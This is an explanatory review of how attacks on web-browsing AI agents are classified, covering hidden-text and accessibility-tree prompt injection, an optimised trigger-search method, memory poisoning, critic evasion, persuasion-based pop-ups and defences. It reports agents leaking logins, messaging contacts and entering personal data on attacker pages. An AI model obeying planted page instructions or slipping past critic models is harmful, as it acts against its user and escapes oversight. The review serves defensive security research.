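# How attacks on web-browsing AI agents are classified: by what they corrupt and by how long the corruption lasts

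## How a browsing agent works and where an attacker can reach it

A web-browsing agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by reading web pages and issuing browser actions such as clicking, typing and opening addresses. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), written by the founder of a company that runs such an agent, dates two commercial versions: Perplexity's browser Comet to July 2025 and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas to October 2025. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, according to its support page *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*.

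A browsing agent reads pages written by strangers, who can write them to target the agent. Researchers classify the resulting attacks in several competing ways: by the part of the agent an attack corrupts, by how long the corruption lasts, by the stage of the attack, or by the trust boundary it crosses. The choice of classification matters to a defender if knowing an attack's class helps to pick the measure that will stop it.

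### One step of the loop

Suppose a user wants the cheapest Xbox controller skin with Batman elements, an example from *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The software around the model loads a shop's page and turns it into an observation, which is whatever the agent receives from the page at that step. It adds the observation to the user's task and the record of earlier steps, then sends the combined text to the model. The model writes its reasoning and then a single action in a fixed format, such as a click on element 31. The software looks up element 31, finds the "Add to Cart" button, clicks it and produces the next observation from the changed page. The cycle repeats until the model issues a stop action or the run reaches a limit, which is 35 steps in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

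Schemes that sort attacks by target follow the stages of this loop. Perception produces the observation, reasoning is the model's choice of what to do, action is what the browser then does, and memory is whatever carries over.

The agent that Zou and colleagues tested could only click, type, hover, press keys, scroll, manage tabs, go to an address, go back and stop. These few actions are enough to do harm, since on some sites just opening an address can place an order. The user's task appeared only in the first observation, while page text arrived at every step, so over a long run most of what the model reads comes from strangers.

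### What the agent receives from a page

*WebArena* (2023), a test environment that many later studies build on, offered the page in three forms. The first is the HTML, which is complete but very long. Vardanyan shows one form field, for a weight in kilograms, that takes over 100 lines. The second is the accessibility tree, the browser's structured list of page elements and their labels, made for screen readers. The same field takes two entries there. The third is a screenshot. *VisualWebArena* (2024) added numbered marks to the screenshot so that the model can refer to an element by its number instead of guessing its coordinates.

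Each form differs from what a person sees. Page code includes comments that the browser never displays, and white text on a white background appears in the code like any other text. Vardanyan describes how the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, used these methods to hide instructions from users of Comet. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Comet could take a series of actions that included fetching a one-time password from the user's email.

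The accessibility tree is a filtered copy of the page. In the usual procedure, as *Region4Web* (2026) describes it, the software requests the tree from Chrome, drops the elements that have no accessible content, and writes out the rest line by line with number, role, name and value. Many of those names come from labels that the page's author wrote for screen readers and that sighted visitors may never see. Atlas relied on such labels to interpret pages, according to *Publishers and Developers*, OpenAI's guide for site owners. The tree also omits some information, so a button without a label may be impossible to identify, and a button hidden behind an open dialog may look as available as the dialog's own buttons.

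A screenshot is closest to what a person sees, but it is static, and models misread crowded screenshots. Vardanyan gives the example of a calendar with 24-pixel day cells. The model misses the right day, and numbered marks on every cell overlap too much to read.

Text forms also lose the visual cues that usually identify an advertisement on screen, and this loss matters more for security. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that once the software has turned the page into text, a third party's advertisement and the shop's own checkout button are both just text.

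It is unclear how much the form matters to an attacker. Korgul and colleagues tried all three forms, singly and combined, and found very small differences in how often attacks succeeded. However, they planted their instructions in ordinary visible fields, such as the location line of a calendar event, so their result does not cover text that a screenshot would not show.

### Context, memory and browser state

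Information lives in three places while an agent works, and an attack can leave something behind in any of them.

The working context is the text the model receives as input during one session. A session covers one user task, from first instruction to final answer. In an agent that keeps its full history, like the one Zou and colleagues used, an instruction from the third page is still in the context when the agent reads the tenth. The software discards the context when the session ends.

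Persistent memory is anything the agent stores in one session and can read in a later one. Some agents have none. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, places agents on a scale from no memory through session memory to persistent memory. It notes that each step up adds personalisation and gives attackers new ways in.

Browser state consists of logins, cookies, open tabs and history, which the browser keeps whether or not an agent is running. Atlas stored this state separately from memories. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* guide to data controls explains that a user could delete cookies without deleting memories, and that deleting every chat removed neither. The agent also had a logged-out mode, which OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes as working without existing cookies or accounts unless the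 user approved. This mode limits what a hijacked agent can do with the user's accounts, but it doesn't change how the content of a page affects the model.

Persistent memory works in a cycle of three steps, which Zou and colleagues call collection, encoding and future task augmentation (retrieval). During collection, the software records the trajectory, which is the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions, including all the page text. It then encodes the trajectory either as raw trajectory memory, which is a word-for-word record, or as consolidated memory, which contains only what a model extracts from it, such as a summary, a fact or a preference. When a new task arrives, the software searches for stored records that resemble it, using shared keywords or a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and adds the best matches to the new session's context.

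With raw memory, a shop's product description can therefore reappear days later in the context of a task on another site. In Zou and colleagues' set-up, it appeared as earlier turns of the agent's own conversation. An attacker doesn't need to break into a database, because the system is designed to store everything the agent saw.

Atlas's browser memories were consolidated. OpenAI's servers summarised the pages a user visited, then immediately deleted the page contents. They deleted the summaries within seven days but kept short statements, such as that the user was planning a trip to Big Sur. A planted instruction would have to survive the summarising to reach a later session. Zou and colleagues tested only raw memory and left open whether consolidation protects the agent or creates new weaknesses.

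### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls part of the input that the user gives the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Browsing agents are exposed mainly to the indirect kind because their tasks require reading text written by strangers.

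Older software had a similar problem, now largely solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". The developer's rules, the user's task and the page text form one sequence of word fragments, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it.

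Developers can mark page text as data and train models to prioritize instructions from the right source. Both measures make a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but neither creates the kind of barrier a database has, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers* quotes OpenAI conceding that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and reports its hope that faster patching will keep lowering the risk.

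The damage comes from what the agent is allowed to do. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy", from a 1988 article by Hardy, for a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. A browsing agent holds the user's signed-in sessions. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) notes that the agent's requests reach a website with a valid login and no sign that a page elsewhere prompted them.

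In a demonstration that Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reported in August 2026, researchers at the security firm Zenity asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. The sign-up page contained hidden instructions, and the agent opened the user's logged-in WhatsApp session and messaged every contact, without the researchers needing a flaw in WhatsApp.

According to *Silent Egress* (2026), a classical confused deputy is unsure whom it serves, whereas a browsing agent is unsure what its user meant. The agent might fetch an address because the user wanted it to or because the page contained an instruction to do so. Programmers can repair a classical deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and would rather limit the harm by placing fixed checks outside the model and giving it fewer privileges whenever it handles outsiders' text.

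Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops code from one origin (roughly, one site) from reading or acting on another origin's content. An agent can still carry information between origins by reading one site and then typing into another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that existing agentic browsers often do this, even when nobody is attacking them.

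### Attackers ranked by access

Attackers differ in how much of this system they can reach. Kim and colleagues distinguish three types. External attackers can only alter things the agent may read, others can write into the user's input, and internal attackers can reach the agent's own components. Browsing agents need a finer ranking of attackers' access.

The attacker with the least control is anyone who can post a review, a comment or a product description. This attacker controls only a few lines on someone else's page, cannot choose who reads them, and does not know what task the agent will be doing. Korgul and colleagues test only text that ordinary users can edit, because they consider it the most realistic means of attack.

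A site owner controls the whole page, including its code, labels and layout, and can change it between visits. An owner who embeds advertising or analytics scripts also places a lot of trust in the companies behind them, which may have nearly the same reach. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a study of sites that offer tools directly to agents, observes that these scripts share the site's origin and can use the same interfaces as the site's main program.

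An attacker can also use a crafted link to bring a chosen user to a prepared page while that user is signed in elsewhere. *ChatGPT Tainted Memories* (Paz, 2025), a post from the security vendor LayerX, reports a case in which the page sent a forged request that used the victim's existing login to write instructions into ChatGPT's memory, without an agent having to read anything. LayerX withheld the technical details, so outsiders cannot check the whole attack chain from the post.

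A malicious browser extension with the right permissions can read and alter every page before the agent sees it, even on legitimate sites. *WebMCP-Phalanx* excludes extensions because they run under a different privilege model from page scripts.

The attacker with the most access can write to the memory store directly. Kim and colleagues place memory poisoning at this level, among internal attacks, and call this level of access severe but less practical. Much of the earlier research assumed that the attacker had this access or shared one memory with the victim. Zou and colleagues instead got their text into memory with the lowest level of access, through a product page or a forum post. An attacker's level of access therefore does not determine which part of the agent the attack will corrupt.

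### Attack success rates

Studies report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieves the stated goal. The goal varies by study. Korgul and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent clicks a planted button or link, whatever it does next. They tested six models from 2025, with 630 trials each, and found success rates from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. They chose a single click because many benchmarks require a longer series of actions, and when an agent completes only some of them, it is hard to tell whether it refused to continue or was unable to.

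Even on the simpler measure, a model can look safer than it is because it is bad at ordinary tasks. Llama 4 Maverick followed 17% of the injections, slightly fewer than the 20% Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed, but it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, against 83% for Sonnet. An agent that makes little progress on its tasks may never reach some of the injections.

Experiments also start at different points. In their main experiments, Zou and colleagues wrote the payload into the stored record, so every trial began with memory already poisoned. When they let agents browse freely, 58.5% to 77.7% of runs picked up the payload, depending on the model and attack. For GPT-OSS-120B under the simplest attack, the success rate was 19.5% when the payload was already in memory and 13.5% when the agent first had to pick it up while browsing.

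In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, an attack succeeds only if the agent finishes granting lasting access to the user's resources, which is more demanding than a click. All 73 undefended attack runs in the paper's main evaluation succeeded. This doesn't show that granting access is easier than clicking a link, because the tasks, models and test sites were all different. Success rates can be compared when a single study changes only one element, such as the model or the defence.

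## Classifying attacks by the part of the agent they corrupt

Many researchers name an attack after the part of the agent that it corrupts. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach in detail. Its five authors work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, and they posted the paper on the preprint server SSRN in March 2026. They define a trap as any content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has built to misdirect or exploit an agent. The attacker changes what the agent reads without changing the model itself.

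One taxonomy sorts attacks, which it calls traps, into six classes by what they target. Content injection traps target perception, semantic manipulation traps target reasoning, cognitive state traps target memory and learning, and behavioural control traps target action. The other two classes reach beyond a single agent. Systemic traps target the combined behaviour of many agents, and human-in-the-loop traps target the person supervising an agent. Every class except human-in-the-loop traps is divided into subclasses, 18 in total.

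### Perception

Content injection exploits the difference between what a page's code contains and what a person sees. The simplest kind, web-standard obfuscation, hides instructions in code comments, invisible text or screen-reader labels. Brave used code comments and invisible text against Comet.

In dynamic cloaking, the server sends agents a page that looks the same as the ordinary one but contains extra instructions. A script on the site looks for signs that a visitor is an agent, such as traces of browser-automation software, the network it connects from or the way it behaves. A person who opens the address later to investigate will probably see nothing unusual, because the server gives them the clean page.

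Steganographic payloads hide instructions in media files, and this subclass covers two different mechanisms. In classical steganography, the attacker stores a message in the least significant bits of an image's colours, and a program has to extract it. In an adversarial perturbation, the attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice, so that a model responds as if the image contained an instruction, and an agent is exposed just by viewing the image.

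Syntactic masking uses formatting languages such as Markdown and LaTeX to hide instructions. For example, a security filter might check a link's destination but not its text, which still reaches the model. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for this technique is limited. Their main example is a study of AI-assisted peer review, which showed that authors can hide instructions to the reviewing model in white or tiny text that survives conversion from PDF. Colouring text to hide it also counts as web-standard obfuscation, so the example does little to show that syntactic masking is a separate technique.

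### Reasoning

Semantic manipulation leads the agent to a conclusion that suits the attacker without giving it an overt command. For example, a seller might use biased phrasing throughout a product's page to present it as the industry's standard choice. An agent that summarises or compares products is then more likely to repeat that judgement. A filter for planted instructions would miss this because the page contains none.

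The evidence for this subclass comes mainly from studies of bias in language models. In one, models judged the same text differently when researchers changed the author's name. In another, shopping agents that had read distressing stories chose less nutritious groceries on a fixed budget. Wording and context clearly influence models, but most of these studies did not test how reliably an attacker could use them to bring about a particular purchase or answer.

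Oversight and critic evasion targets the checks around the agent. In some systems, a second model, called a critic, reviews actions before the agent takes them. The attacker presents a harmful request as a security exercise or teaching material so that the critic lets it through. This subclass fits poorly in a class defined by the absence of commands, since the attack includes a request that the framing disguises.

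Persona hyperstition is a feedback loop. People repeatedly describe a model as having a certain personality, and the descriptions reach the model through web searches or later training. Its answers then begin to match the descriptions, which prompts more of them. Franklin and colleagues suggest that this may explain how the chatbot Grok identified itself in July 2025.

### Memory and learning

Cognitive state traps corrupt what an agent has stored or learned. Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. An attacker can poison the collection by publishing false statements on web pages that are copied into it, or by uploading a file to a company wiki that the agent indexes automatically. The agent then treats the attacker's claims as facts.

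Latent memory poisoning targets the agent's records of past sessions. The planted content looks harmless when the agent stores it and does damage only when a particular later task leads the agent to retrieve it. Zou and colleagues carried out such an attack through product pages and forum posts.

Contextual learning traps exploit a model's ability to learn a task from a few worked examples in its input, or from rewards it receives while running. If an attacker corrupts the examples, the model imitates the wrong pattern even though the user's question hasn't changed.

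### Action

Behavioural control traps are explicit commands that make the agent use its abilities for the attacker's purposes. One example is an embedded jailbreak sequence, a prompt that gets a model to disregard its safety training but is placed on a web page instead of typed by a user. Deceptive pop-ups and fake phone notifications also belong to this category.

A data exfiltration trap gets the agent to collect private information and send it to the attacker. It works only if the attacker controls something the agent reads and the agent can both read private data and send information out. Franklin and colleagues treat this as a case of the confused deputy problem.

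Sub-agent spawning traps target systems in which an agent can create other agents and delegate work to them. An attacker might use a malicious code repository to get the agent to start a separate reviewer with instructions from the repository. The reviewer has its parent's privileges and could vote to approve harmful code. Attackers often chain these methods, for instance by using a jailbreak to stop the model from refusing and then telling it to send out data.

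### Groups of agents and human supervisors

A systemic trap relies on many agents reacting alike because they run on similar models, and it doesn't need to take over any single agent. In a congestion trap, a false signal sends them all after the same limited resource at once. In an interdependence cascade, each agent's reaction becomes the next agent's input, much as automated traders amplified one large sale in the 2010 Flash Crash. In tacit collusion, a public signal, such as a manipulated demand index, helps pricing agents keep prices high without communicating. A compositional fragment trap splits an instruction into harmless-looking pieces across several sources, and cooperating agents put them back together. In a Sybil attack, one attacker runs many false identities to sway a group's decision.

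Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to target the person supervising it. The agent might produce output that tires its reviewer into approving things, or a technical summary that a non-expert would probably authorise.

The evidence for both classes is thinner. The paper itself calls them more theoretical, although The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes Franklin as writing on X that "Every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks". The paper's support for compositional fragments comes from experiments on individual models, in which several trigger phrases set off hidden behaviour only when all were present. Its extension of this result to several cooperating agents is conjecture.

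### The case for a map of components

Classifying attacks by target shows developers where each part of an agent is exposed, since they build agents out of parts that read pages, plan, store records and act. For example, someone who maintains the software that turns pages into observations can look up the four kinds of content injection and check for each. The classification also shows that many categories of attack have no standard benchmark, and Franklin and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how well deployed agents would withstand those attacks.

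*From Thinker to Society* (2026) divides agents into perception, brain, memory and action. It argues that each component has its own kinds of vulnerability and therefore needs its own specialised defences. This is a much stronger claim than saying the classes make a useful checklist, because separate defences work only if an attack's class identifies the component where the defence should go. A checklist only has to include every attack, even if some appear twice.

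### Where other schemes draw the lines

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, use only three layers: perception, decision and execution. They count poisoned memory as corruption of the decision layer, along with attacker-written plans and triggers planted during training, because all of these change what the agent is trying to do.

Their execution-side abuse also covers different cases from behavioural control. It includes excessive permissions and cases where the page changes between the agent's decision and its click, so the click lands on something else. An injected command to send out data counts as input-side corruption, because it enters through what the agent reads.

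Chen and colleagues add a separate set of labels for how an attack takes effect. In their example, an agent has to download one invoice from a customer portal, where a malicious banner tells it to export the full session history. The agent has broad permission to upload files, and no step requires approval. The banner is input-side corruption. If its instruction became the agent's plan, they call this objective corruption. If the agent was still pursuing the invoice and the loose permissions allowed the export, they call it environmental misbinding. If the agent interpreted the task too broadly, without clear steering by an attacker, they call it scope overreach.

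Chen and colleagues also sort failures by the stage at which the cause arose: creation, deployment, operation or maintenance. They think a list of components alone leaves too much out, because the same model can behave well in one environment and fail in another. A mistake that appears while the agent is running may come from its training data or from the permissions it received before release.

Kim and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's access and separately list seven risks that form a chain. The chain begins with untrusted inputs, continues with failures in the model, such as following the wrong instructions or letting data flow from any input to any output, and ends with consequences such as leaked data, unauthorised actions or wasted resources. One of their examples is EchoLeak, an attack that used a malicious document in a company email. They trace it from an untrusted input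 through uncontrolled data flow to a leak, without assigning it to one component.

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on research agents more finely, into 14 classes. Each class targets a boundary where one part of the agent trusts another, such as that between its planner and its tools. The class names follow no single principle. Planning-layer manipulation is named after a component, web search result poisoning after a route, and denial-of-wallet, in which the attacker runs up the user's costs, after a result. The paper records what went wrong separately, under headings such as using a forbidden tool or obeying someone without the necessary authority.

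They also ran the attacks on eight agent designs that shared one underlying model. Turning off persistent memory in their test agents reduced successful retrieval poisoning and planning manipulation by up to 35%, so changing one component affected attacks classified under other components. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Direct prompt injection succeeds in at least 30% of runs on every design in one table, but the average given in the text is below 20%.

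*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) sorts 284 distinct attacks, drawn from 98 sources, into eight classes according to the mechanism that makes each attack work. It separately records the component each attack targets, where the attacker inserts it, what activates it and how long it persists. The same trick stays in the same class whether it arrives by email or through a web page.

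### One attack in several classes

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a phone case. The product page contains a screen-reader label, invisible on the screen, that tells the agent to copy the user's address and order history into a form on another site, and the agent does so. In Franklin and colleagues' scheme, the hidden label is web-standard obfuscation, a type of attack on perception, and the result is data exfiltration, a type of attack on action.

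The table applies each scheme's rules to the same attack.

| Scheme | Class of the attack | What decides the class |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin and colleagues | Content injection and behavioural control | The text is invisible to people; private data leaves |
| Chen and colleagues | Input-side corruption, taking effect as objective corruption | Where the instruction entered; whether it became the agent's plan |
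| Kim and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection, leading to wrong instruction following and a data leak | The attacker's access, then the chain of failures |
| Puppala and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection, with the outcome recorded separately | The trust boundary under attack |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Prompt injection and action hijacking | The mechanism that made the attack work |

The error came between perception and action, when the model treated a seller's text as an order from its user. The software that built the observation had passed the label on accurately, and the browser filled in and submitted the form exactly as the model told it to. The reasoning class excludes overt commands, so it doesn't cover this attack, even though the error looks like a failure of reasoning.

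*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) notes that published attacks, too, often enter an agent in one place and cause a failure in another. It classifies papers by where the failure appears, and counts 54 for reasoning, 41 for action selection, 6 for perception and 5 for observation. Injection attacks mostly cause failures in action selection and reasoning, although many of them enter through content that the agent reads. Counting entry points instead would therefore give a very different answer about which component is most exposed.

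*Harness Matters* (2026), a study of web agents, avoids this choice by recording a result at each step. For an attack from a website, it records whether the injected text reached the agent's observation and, later, whether the browser blocked or carried out the unsafe action.

Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that some traps may overlap, and their citations show this overlap. They cite WASP, a benchmark for prompt injection against web agents, under both content injection and behavioural control. They do the same with a study of a single image that jailbreaks vision models.

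The paper distinguishes the two classes partly by visibility. It describes embedded jailbreaks as ordinary, visible elements, unlike instructions hidden in a page's code. Yet the benchmark results it cites for embedded jailbreaks often involve hidden page elements, and elsewhere it describes the image's alterations as subtle noise.

Whether a person can see the instruction also doesn't depend on which part of the agent the attack corrupts. If the seller moved the instruction from the label into the visible product description, the attack would no longer count as web-standard obfuscation, because a person looking at the page could notice it. An agent that reads the accessibility tree would still receive much the same words and might do exactly the same thing.

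The scheme also partly sorts attacks by duration. Franklin and colleagues write that perception traps are transient, while some cognitive state traps, those that attack memory stores and document collections, last across sessions and users. Other cognitive state traps are short-lived, such as a corrupted example in the working context, which disappears when the session ends. An attack can also change class over time. If the shopping agent stored the product page word for word, the hidden label could return in a later session, and the attack on perception would become an attack on memory without further action by the attacker.

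### Working with overlapping classes

When categories overlap, the same attack can be counted twice, so Truong-Le and colleagues set rules for borderline cases. For example, they class an attack as memory poisoning only if it depends on corrupting persistent memory or a retrieval store, not if the memory merely delivers an instruction.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents with physical bodies, classifies each attack using an ordered list of questions, and the first "yes" determines the class. This makes the results repeatable, but they depend on the order of the questions. The survey checks whether malicious information came from memory or a tool's output before it checks whether the attacker altered a plan or a tool call, so an attack's entry point tends to determine its class.

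Designers have less need for mutually exclusive classes. Chen and colleagues state that real incidents don't fit neatly into their categories, which are meant to help decide where to place controls. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the six trap classes this way and derives three requirements from them. A system should distinguish what an agent has encountered from what it has verified. It should record where stored memories came from and let people correct or delete them. Something outside the model should authorise the agent's actions.

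These requirements apply whether the phone-case attack is classified under perception or action. Both labels are useful to a designer, because the hidden text is a reason to check what goes into the observation and the leak is a reason to check what the agent may send to other sites. This supports using the map as a checklist, but it offers little support for the claim in *From Thinker to Society* that each component needs its own defences. A check outside the model could stop the agent from submitting the form whether the instruction came from a hidden label, a visible description or a poisoned memory.

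## Attacks on perception, reasoning and control within one session

Many attacks on browsing agents last for a single session because the payload sits in the working context, which the software discards when the task ends. The consequences can last much longer, since nobody can take back a password that the agent has typed into the wrong form.

Franklin and colleagues classify hidden content as an attack on perception, misleading content as an attack on reasoning, and planted commands as an attack on action, where the attacker takes control of the agent. But most experiments mix the three, and it is often unclear which part of an attack made it succeed.

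### Text hidden in page code

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, measured how often hidden text changes a model's summary of a web page. They built 282 pages in matching pairs, including news articles, product listings and reviews. One page in each pair was clean, and the other contained an instruction hidden from visitors. For each instruction, they randomly picked one of eight hiding places, including code comments, transparent text, image descriptions, screen-reader labels and the metadata at the top of the file. They gave the model each page's full code and rendered text, asked for a one-paragraph summary, and read the summaries to see when the model had followed the hidden instruction.

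Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model from April 2025, followed the hidden instruction on 41 of 140 injected pages, or 29%. Google's smaller Gemma 9B followed it on 22, or 16%. In one example, a hidden instruction to write like a pirate turned a neutral summary of a customer reviews page into pirate talk.

Success depended heavily on where the instructions were hidden. Of the 41 attacks that succeeded against Llama, 17 used metadata, 12 used comments, 10 used transparent text and 2 used a hidden script. Instructions in screen-reader labels and image descriptions never worked on Llama or Gemma. Many browsing agents read the accessibility tree instead of the page code, and the tree normally leaves out comments and metadata, so those agents would not have received most of the instructions that worked here.

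The experiment also tested models that could only write summaries, not click anything, and a request for a different tone barely conflicts with what the user asked for. A model might comply with that request and still refuse to send out the user's data. Verma and Yadav also scored how similar the clean and injected summaries were, but they give no score for two summaries of the same clean page, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference the injection caused.

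### Triggers in the accessibility tree

Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, got much higher success rates through the accessibility tree by using a different kind of payload. They searched for a trigger to use in place of an English instruction. A trigger is a string of word fragments that makes a chosen reply very likely, even if the string means nothing to a person. Their agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, in the research framework BrowserGym.

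The search uses the model's own weights to estimate which change to the trigger would make the attacker's chosen action more probable. It makes a change, checks the result and repeats. To find a trigger that works whatever the user has asked for, the researchers added up the loss over many prompts:

$$\min_{t}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta\left(y \mid a_i \,\|\, t \,\|\, b_i\right)$$

Here $t$ is the trigger, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the parts of prompt $i$ before and after it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$, the action the attacker wants, such as a click on a particular advertisement. Each prompt contains a different user goal, so a trigger scores well only if it produces the same action for nearly all the prompts.

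The researchers did this for five real websites, using 25 goals to find each trigger and 200 to test it. Even on the site where the attack was least effective, 83% of the model's replies set off the attacker's action. Some failures came when the user's instruction pointed to one obvious action, such as clicking the site's logo. In others, the model began by reasoning aloud instead of going straight to an action.

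Johnson and colleagues then looked for a single trigger that would work on many login pages. They simulated a malicious browser extension that inserts the trigger to make the agent send the user's login details to an outsider. They trained the trigger on eight pages and tested it on eleven others. On three of those, the agent leaked both the username and password, and on six it leaked at least one. An extension that can rewrite a login page could usually read the password itself, so the experiment is more useful as a test of how well triggers work on new pages than as a new way to steal passwords.

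The triggers for the five websites failed on two other small models, Llama 2 and Mistral. This limits the attack, because the search needs a model's weights and most commercial agents run on models whose weights are secret. Earlier research did produce triggers that also worked on other models, by searching against several models at once.

The trigger enters through the accessibility tree, but the tree represents the page accurately. The trigger influences which action the model chooses, and hiding it affects whether a person would notice it. The result is therefore evidence about control at least as much as about perception.

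### Fonts, images and pages served only to agents

A web page can supply its own font, which determines the shape the browser draws for each character. An attacker can swap the shapes so the screen shows one sentence while the code contains another. An agent that reads the page as text gets the characters in the code, while an agent that reads screenshots gets roughly what a person sees.

Text inside an image reaches agents that look at screenshots, though it may be missing from text versions of the page. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) placed an image on a test site, containing text that suggested more content would load after a refresh. OpenOperator, which combines screenshots with page code, kept reloading the page for several minutes and then crashed. A person could have read the same text, so the attack did not depend on hiding it.

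Dynamic cloaking is harder to detect than either of these. Comparing a page's text with its screenshot could reveal a swapped font, because the two would disagree. A cloaking server can send the agent a page whose text and screenshot match, so detecting the attack requires comparing that page with the one a person receives. Verma and Yadav used static files that were the same for every visitor, so their success rates don't cover cloaking.

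### Persuasion and fake steps

Attackers can also make a harmful step look like part of the task, without hiding anything. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, adapted con artists' methods to browsing agents and called the result AgentBait. In their main example, an agent is filling in a survey when a pop-up asks it to verify the user's identity. The agent enters the user's personal details and continues the survey.

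Wu and colleagues classify each attack by whether the page contradicts what the agent already knows, as a misspelled bank address does, and by how the attacker's aim relates to the user's task. The aim may conflict with the task, for example when an agent asked to read product reviews is made to download a program. It may go beyond the task but look consistent with it, as when the agent gives a bank card number while registering on a website. The agent's action may also match the request exactly and still be harmful because the page is fake.

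The researchers combined these patterns with five kinds of persuasion, four harmful outcomes and five settings, such as online shopping and job applications. This gave them 500 tasks, which they ran on five open-source agents with default settings. All five used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The attacks succeeded in 67.5% of runs on average.

| What the page claims | Action conflicts with the task | Action goes beyond the task | Action matches the task |
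|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts what the agent knows | 53.4% | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Doesn't contradict what the agent knows | 55.4% | 75.2% | Not counted as an attack |

The attack worked more often the closer the harmful action was to the user's task. In the 81% group, the agent did the kind of thing the user had asked for, but on a page that contradicted the information the agent had. A monitor that checks only for departures from the user's task would not detect these attacks.

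The two most effective kinds of persuasion were presenting an extra step as part of the task, with a success rate of 76.0%, and claiming to come from a trusted source, with 75.8%. Wu and colleagues tested the extra step separately with a course registration form. The attack succeeded in 55% of runs even without persuasive text, which suggests that these agents often completed whatever the form contained. Adding a line that presented the step as part of registering for the same course raised the success rate to 78.4%, while a line naming a different course lowered it to 48.4%. In a similar test, removing words such as "official" and "government" reduced the success of the trusted-source attacks by 14.3% on average.

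Safety training gave some protection. Of the failed attacks, 72% failed because the model refused to continue, which it did most often when the page requested something obviously sensitive. Attacks that sought bank cards, identity numbers and similar data succeeded 56.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for attacks that sought permissions such as access to the user's location or camera. On copies of 26 real websites, the success rate fell by 12.4%, mostly because the agents got lost or crashed on the more complicated pages.

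AgentBait is less distinct from prompt injection than Wu and colleagues suggest, because a pop-up that asks for an identity number is also telling the agent to do something. The difference is that ordinary websites make such requests all the time, and the request would make sense to any visitor. A filter that removed every request from a page would also remove the forms that the agent needs.

In *LoginTrap* (August 2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to logins. They copied real pages and added a pop-up that presents logging in as necessary to continue. A program writes the pop-up's text for each page without information about the user's task or which agent will visit. The login button leads to a page the attacker controls, and the attack counts as a success only if the agent enters the user's information there. The average success rate was 86% across models and 79% across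 agent designs.

These rates are higher than those for sensitive data in AgentBait, but the pages and tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't show that agents have become easier to fool. The rates also apply only once the agent is on a copied page, and don't measure how often an attacker can get it there.

### The AgentBait defence

Wu and colleagues also built a defence called SUPERVISOR, which checks each risky action before the browser carries it out. It uses a language model to compare the page with facts the agent already has, such as the correct email address for a job application. It also works out from the user's request which operations the task needs and how sensitive the data may be. If an action fails either check, SUPERVISOR blocks it and records the reason.

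SUPERVISOR reduced the attacks' success rate by 78.1%, which would bring a rate of 67.5% down to about 15%. Tasks took 7.7% longer on average, and completion of 500 ordinary tasks fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. An existing defence called AGrail reduced attack success by 63.9% and lowered completion further, to 72.4%. Adding safety warnings to the agent's planning instructions barely affected the agent's ordinary performance, but it was the weakest of the defences compared.

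The test suited the defence because Wu and colleagues defined their attacks by the same two kinds of mismatch that SUPERVISOR checks for. The tasks also supplied the facts it needed. In one case where the defence succeeded, the agent had background information that the official job application required no sensitive information, so a request for an identity number was easy to recognise as suspicious. Few real users would think to provide that. When the user made a vague request such as "complete the form", SUPERVISOR sometimes treated entering private information as part of the job. The researchers left open how it would perform against attackers who adapt to it.

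### False information and endless loops

An agent can also fail because the information it finds is false, or because the links it follows lead in a circle. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the two problems separately. The agents used search and citation tools rather than a browser, and the attacker could alter what the tools returned.

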